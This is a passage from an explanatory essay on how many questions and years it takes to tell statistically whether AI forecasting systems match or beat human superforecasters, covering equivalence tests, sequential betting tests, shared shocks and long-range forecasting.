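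The researchers therefore also ran a live test on 64 open prediction markets between 15 and 26 August 2025, where outcomes could not leak because nobody knew them yet. The system got a Brier score of 0.1002. The researchers describe it as highly competitive with the market consensus, but they also call the sample modest and acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system from the consensus statistically.

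If the system and the market typically differed by 10 percentage points and θ(1−θ) averaged 0.10, the smallest detectable gap in Brier score was about 0.022, more than a fifth of the system's own score. If they typically differed by only 5 points, the smallest detectable gap was about 0.011. All the forecasts came from the same twelve days, so the effective number of questions may have been lower than the actual number. The system was compared with the market, not with a panel of superforecasters, so even a clear win would not have shown directly that it was better than superforecasters.

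On a larger set of 1,610 market questions that had already resolved, the system did slightly worse than the consensus. This set has about 25 times as many questions as the smaller test, so it can detect a gap about one-fifth as large, if the system and the consensus differ by similar amounts in both. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked. The larger test relied on a search engine to hide the past year's news, while the smaller test avoided that problem but had too few questions.

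### What it would take to show that they are equal

"Not significantly different" may only mean that the contest was too short to detect a difference, but people tend to repeat it as "equal" as results spread. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten was citing ForecastBench for the claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans. Telling the Future was more careful in August, comparing the recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

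An ordinary significance test also makes it easier for a developer to claim parity when the comparison is less precise. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.02 worse than that of superforecasters, and the measured gap is the same. If the standard error is 0.006, the gap is significant and the system fails. If the standard error is 0.012 because the system answered fewer questions, the gap isn't significant, and the developer can announce that the system is statistically indistinguishable from the best humans.

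An equivalence test reverses this. Before anyone sees the scores, the organisers set a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the machine is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that. They declare the forecasters equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely within the margin on either side of zero, so organisers can no longer declare equivalence just because a noisy contest yielded a wide interval.

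The 90% interval for Metaculus's spring contest runs from −4.3 to 1.8 points, which supports equivalence within a margin of 5 points but not 4. The summer interval runs from −5.6 to 5.0, so it doesn't support equivalence even within 5 points, although the measured gap was closer to zero. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, the combined estimate is −1.0, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6, which supports equivalence within 4 points.

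Whether 4 points is a sensible margin is a judgement, but other results can inform it. The best single bot trailed the Pros by 4.5 points in spring, so a margin of 5 would allow it to count as their equal, which few people who have watched these contests would accept. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters has a 90% interval from −0.016 to 0.025, so counting the two as equal requires a margin of at least 0.025. But the superforecasters beat the market price by only 0.017, so with that margin a program that copied the price could also count as their equal, given enough questions.

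The number of questions depends on the margin and on how close the forecasters really are. For 80% power when the true gap is zero, it is 8.56 × variance/margin². If the true gap is half the margin, the requirement nearly triples. These counts use the standard deviation of 18 points from Metaculus's spring contest and assume independent questions:

| Margin | Error with the same cost at even odds | Questions if the true gap is zero | Questions if it is half the margin |
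|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 percentage points | 110 | 330 |
| 3 points | 12 percentage points | 310 | 910 |
| 2 points | 10 percentage points | 710 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 7 percentage points | 2,800 | 8,100 |

A developer claiming only that a system is no worse than the experts can skip the second of the two tests, because the claim would still hold if the system were much better. With a margin of 2 points and a true gap of zero, the remaining test takes about 510 questions instead of the 710 needed for both, which is still five times as many as the Pros answered in spring.

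## How many years a verdict takes

At Metaculus's current pace, the 510 questions in the last example would take the Pros and the bots about a year and eight months. The main tournament repeats every four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), and the Pros answer about a hundred questions each time. In general,

years to a verdict = questions needed ÷ independent questions resolved per year + the wait for the last one to resolve.

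The wait for results was short in the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, because Metaculus chose events that would resolve by the end of May. For questions about the 2030s, waiting would take up most of the time needed to rank forecasters, because asking more questions this year doesn't make any of them resolve sooner.

### Seasons needed to detect a small gap

Detecting a gap with 80% power takes (2.8 × one season's standard error/gap)² seasons. The standard error was about 3.2 points in summer 2026 and 1.8 in spring. This table is arithmetic from those two numbers, and it assumes independent seasons of equal size and a gap that never changes:

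| True gap | At summer's precision | At spring's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 seasons (1 year) | 1 season (4 months) |
| 2 points | 20 seasons (7 years) | 7 seasons (2 years) |
| 1 point | 80 seasons (27 years) | 26 seasons (9 years) |
| 0.5 points | 320 seasons (107 years) | 104 seasons (35 years) |

The two columns differ because the bots' lead or deficit varied much more from question to question in summer. Future seasons could resemble either one. The numbers in both columns are too low if a common shock affects the questions within a season. A correlation of 0.02 between questions would roughly triple every number.

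If the Pros answered every scored question in the tournament (297 in spring), the time needed to detect a 2-point gap would fall from 7 years to a little over 2. But that would take three times as much of the Pros' time.

Other contests that mix people and AI systems produce results more slowly. At spring's level of noise, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 640 questions. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty per season, so it would need four years. The 2027 contest run with the blog Astral Codex Ten is open to AI agents and will have roughly 35 questions for the year, according to the blog's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*. At that rate, 640 questions would take 18 years.

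### US presidential elections

Presidential elections are an extreme case, with one national result every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it takes to tell a good election forecaster from a bad one. They first compared a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin with a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, as the site FiveThirtyEight did over four elections. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind. She needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

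They also compared probabilities. Suppose the favourite has an 89% chance in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final forecast for Joe Biden in 2020, and a perfect forecaster always says 89%. After 28 years, she has a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 50%. Reaching that 95% chance takes 100 years against a rival who always says 70%, and 2,588 years against one who always says 85%.

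A 95% chance of being ahead requires a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. The contests above used a stricter standard of 2.8, under which the contest against the rival who says 85% would take about 7,700 years.

Each election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but these tend to swing together. Grimmer and colleagues derive the same formula as the one given earlier for periods with a shared shock. To see how much the states help, they treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew thousands of years of simulated elections from it, and compared the model with four rivals:

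| Rival forecast | Brier score across states | Absolute error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 years | 156 years |
| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,612 years |
| The Economist | 84 years | over 4,000 years |
| The betting market PredictIt | 88 years | 176 years |

The table shows how many years it takes before 95% of the simulated score differences lie within a range that excludes zero. Even the 56 years in the top row include 714 state results. By then, a significance test would detect a difference only about half the time, and reaching 80% power would take roughly twice as long.

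The times in the right-hand column are so much longer because a few close states decide the national result. A forecast can be clearly worse across all the states and still come close on the electoral votes.

The simulation also assumes the same conditions in every election. Grimmer and colleagues call this a best case, and their comparison of real forecasts suggests why. Forecasts based on polls were closer to the popular vote in 2008 and 2012, while forecasts based on the economy and similar "fundamentals" were closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals.

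Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had worked on The Economist's forecast, discussed the paper four days later in a blog post, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). In the full title he also asks why forecasters don't put so much effort into them.

Scoring the forecast margin in each state, instead of just the winner, would provide more information per election. If a forecaster's mistake is to expect the wrong margin, the actual margin in an evenly divided state carries about 1.6 times as much information as the winner alone. In a state where the favourite has a 98% chance, it carries about 8 times as much. But the margins also move together across states, so ranking the forecasters would still take many elections.

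### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

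Thirty-eight questions are enough to rule out only very large differences between groups. Suppose the questions were independent yes-or-no questions with true probabilities of 10% or 90%. For an 80% chance of a significant result, one group would have to give the true probabilities and the other would have to miss them by about 27 percentage points, for example by giving 37% to an event with a 10% chance. The questions about quantities, such as the price of hydrogen, can carry more information than yes-or-no questions, but the links between questions reduce the total information.

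The tournament did detect a large gap between educated members of the public and the median participant, who scored 1.82 standard deviations higher. With similar noise, a gap of 0.18 takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect as one of 1.82. The finding of parity therefore means that the groups were not as far apart as the participants and the public were, but it provides little evidence about smaller differences in skill.

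Four questions about AI also show how counting linked outcomes separately can exaggerate the evidence. AI systems did much better than expected on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given those four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the odds would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect one surprise, the speed of AI progress, the odds are closer to 2.5 to 1.

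The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

### Forecasters that change before the verdict

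Forecasters also change over a seven-year contest. Metaculus projects that AI systems could pass its Pros by mid-2027, but a 20-season contest that began in summer 2026 would end about six years too late to test that projection. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a specialised system that leads today may be ordinary long before its lead is statistically significant.

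Rapid improvement can also shorten the wait. Suppose the machine leads by 1 point in the first season and gains another point in each later season. If every season's estimate is as precise as summer's, a test of the average lead reaches 80% power after six or seven seasons, or a little over two years. With a constant lead of 1 point, that would take 27 years. But averaging can also hide a change. If a machine trails the humans by 5 points one year and leads by 5 the next, its average lead is zero, even though the two were never equal.

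Long-range questions make this worse. A model's forecasts for 2036 can be stored and scored that year, but nobody will still be using the model. The scores would matter mainly as evidence about the method that produced the forecasts, if later systems still use it.

Human forecasters change too. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Suppose the human in the earlier example, whose error of 12 points is unrelated to the machine's error of 10, sees the machine's forecast and submits the average of the two. His error falls to about 8 points, so he beats the machine although he is the weaker forecaster without it. A contest under those conditions measures whether a person can add something to an AI forecast, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether people or machines forecast better on their own. Organisers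 who want to make that comparison have to limit people's use of AI, or at least record it.

### When to pool records from different versions

Adding up results from several versions of a system can be misleading about the latest version. Metaculus picks a new team of bots each season, so its combined results can support a claim about how the best bots have done on average, but they support a claim about the current bots only if the earlier ones were about equally good.

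Pooling seasons can help even when a system has improved. Suppose it has played two seasons, each with a standard error of 3.2 points. Averaging them lowers the standard error to 2.3 but makes the current version look worse by half the improvement between the seasons. If the system improved by less than about 4.5 points, the average is typically closer to the current gap than the latest season alone. But the usual 95% confidence interval around the average contains the current gap less than 95% of the time, and only about 83% of the time after an improvement of 4.5 points.

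A developer can measure the improvement directly by running the old version alongside the new one for a season. The two versions' forecasts will often be close, so a paired comparison can measure the difference between them much more precisely than the difference between either version and the humans. The old version needs access to current news, or the comparison will exaggerate the improvement.

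The developer should also announce the pooling rule before the results come in. Otherwise it can treat an updated bot as the same system after a good season and as a new one after a bad season.

### Checking the score before the end

Few people will wait seven years before checking the scores, but an ordinary significance test assumes that the number of questions was fixed in advance. It gives too many false positives if an analyst keeps testing and stops at the first significant result. If two forecasters are equally good and the analyst tests their accumulated scores after every season, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% over five seasons and 25% over twenty. With no limit on the number of seasons, a false positive is eventually certain. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated forecast comparisons with early stopping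 and found that commonly used tests at the 5% level gave false positives up to 15% of the time.

They propose a test that works like a series of bets. In the coin contest, the human says 50%, the machine says 60%, and they tie in Brier score if the coin lands heads 55% of the time. A gambler who backs the machine starts with a capital of 1. After each head she multiplies it by 0.60/0.55, or 1.09, and after each tail by 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. If the true rate of heads is 55%, her expected capital after the next toss is

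0.55 × (0.60/0.55) + 0.45 × (0.40/0.45) = 0.60 + 0.40 = 1

times what she has now. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. So as long as the human is at least as good as the machine, no amount of play gives her an expected profit, and the chance that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

That limit covers the entire contest, so she can check her capital after every toss and stop whenever she likes. A second gambler backs the human so that either side can win, and the organisers declare a winner when either gambler's capital reaches 40. This keeps the total chance of a false verdict at 5% or less.

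The betting test has less power than the ordinary test. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the gambler who backs the machine has an 80% chance of reaching 40 within about 1,050 tosses, while the ordinary test needs 750 for the same power. But half of these contests will end within about 590 tosses, so the typical wait can be shorter. Both of the gambler's figures hold only if she knows the true rate and sizes her bets accordingly. In a real contest she has to guess the rate, and bad guesses slow the growth of her capital.

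Henzi and Ziegel's test has another drawback for comparing people with AI. Its hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every point in time. If a machine was better only during one busy month, the test could reject that hypothesis even though the machine was worse overall.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference instead. They calculate a confidence interval that an analyst can update after every outcome, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the average difference up to that point. The difference may change over time, so the method suits a series of contests between changing versions, as long as the claim is about the average difference. Their main results need a bounded score, so a contest using the log score would have to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%, as Metaculus does.

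One study compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. In the 2019 World Series, the two differed by 3 to 12 percentage points on each game. The Vegas odds were better over the whole period, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. Even at about 2,500 games a year, that took about four years.

Tournament questions usually overlap, unlike the tosses in a single series. If ten questions about the same war are open at once, the gambler can't multiply the ten results as though each bet was settled before the next was placed. Henzi and Ziegel note that a plain average of such results remains valid even when they are linked. The organisers could therefore multiply her capital once, by the average of the ten results, although her capital would then grow more slowly.

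### When months are enough

Large gaps can be detected within weeks, without special tests. For the Pros' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.00001. Given how much the score differences varied that quarter, detecting a 20-point gap with 80% power takes about 35 questions. The Pros answered that many in about five weeks.

Small gaps can also be quick to detect if questions are easy to produce. With the summer's level of noise, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,000 independent questions. The automated system described earlier wrote and resolved 1,499 questions for a single quarter, so two AI systems could answer enough of them in about four months. Human experts would take far longer, and shared shocks would raise the number of questions needed for both humans and AI systems.

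Shorter contests don't completely solve the problem of shared shocks. Metaculus runs a smaller bot tournament, MiniBench, every two weeks, or 26 times a year. But a war or a stock market fall that lasts six months can affect 13 rounds in a row.

Someone who needs forecasts for the next few weeks may not have to wait long to find out which system is better. Such a quick verdict covers short-term questions with answers that are easy to look up. Good Judgment says the questions in Metaculus's contests are all short-term, and that this "necessarily limits the conclusions".

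### From short-range to long-range skill

An AI system's advantage may change with the time horizon. Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters to forecast the Pope's travel. Those newsletters help predict trips in the next few months, but not who will be Pope in 2045. But according to Telling the Future, AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, which could matter more when there is no relevant news yet.

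Superforecasters did as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60, which suggests that human forecasting skill lasts for most of a year. There is little evidence for longer periods. Astral Codex Ten mentions one promising study of 25-year forecasts, but it covers only humans.

Old predictions are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this forecast right for different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions.

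The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an indirect check. Its forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. An observer who trusted only the more accurate forecasters would therefore end up with roughly the same risk estimates as before. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right. The check is also imprecise. With 169 forecasters, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.15. If half the variance in their accuracy scores was luck, the true correlation with skill could be as large as 0.2.

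A short-range verdict is better evidence of long-range skill when skill at the two ranges is more strongly correlated. Suppose skill follows a bell curve at each range, and a machine is known to be one standard deviation better than a human at short range. The machine then has a 76% chance of being better at long range too if the correlation is 0.7, and a 59% chance if it is 0.3. No one has measured this correlation for AI systems at horizons of a decade or more.

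Forecasting skill may also differ by subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, both superforecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts see these misses as one large correlated error, which good forecasters will sometimes make. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, which works well on most questions, works badly for AI. If they are right, a strong record on elections and prices would be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast AI progress over the next decade.

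Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment would remove an AI's knowledge of modern events and have it forecast them. If the removal were complete, that would avoid waiting years for questions to resolve. But the experiment could test the AI only on the one history that happened, so the answers to thousands of questions about the same decades might still depend on a few wars, recessions and inventions.

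A slower test is to give the same people and AI systems similar questions that resolve after one month, one year and five years. If scores are as noisy as they were in spring, finding out whether a 3-point lead at one month has disappeared at five years takes about 570 independent questions at each of those two horizons. If the organisers collected the forecasts in 2027, they would have to wait until 2032 for the five-year results, which would be for the AI systems of 2027.
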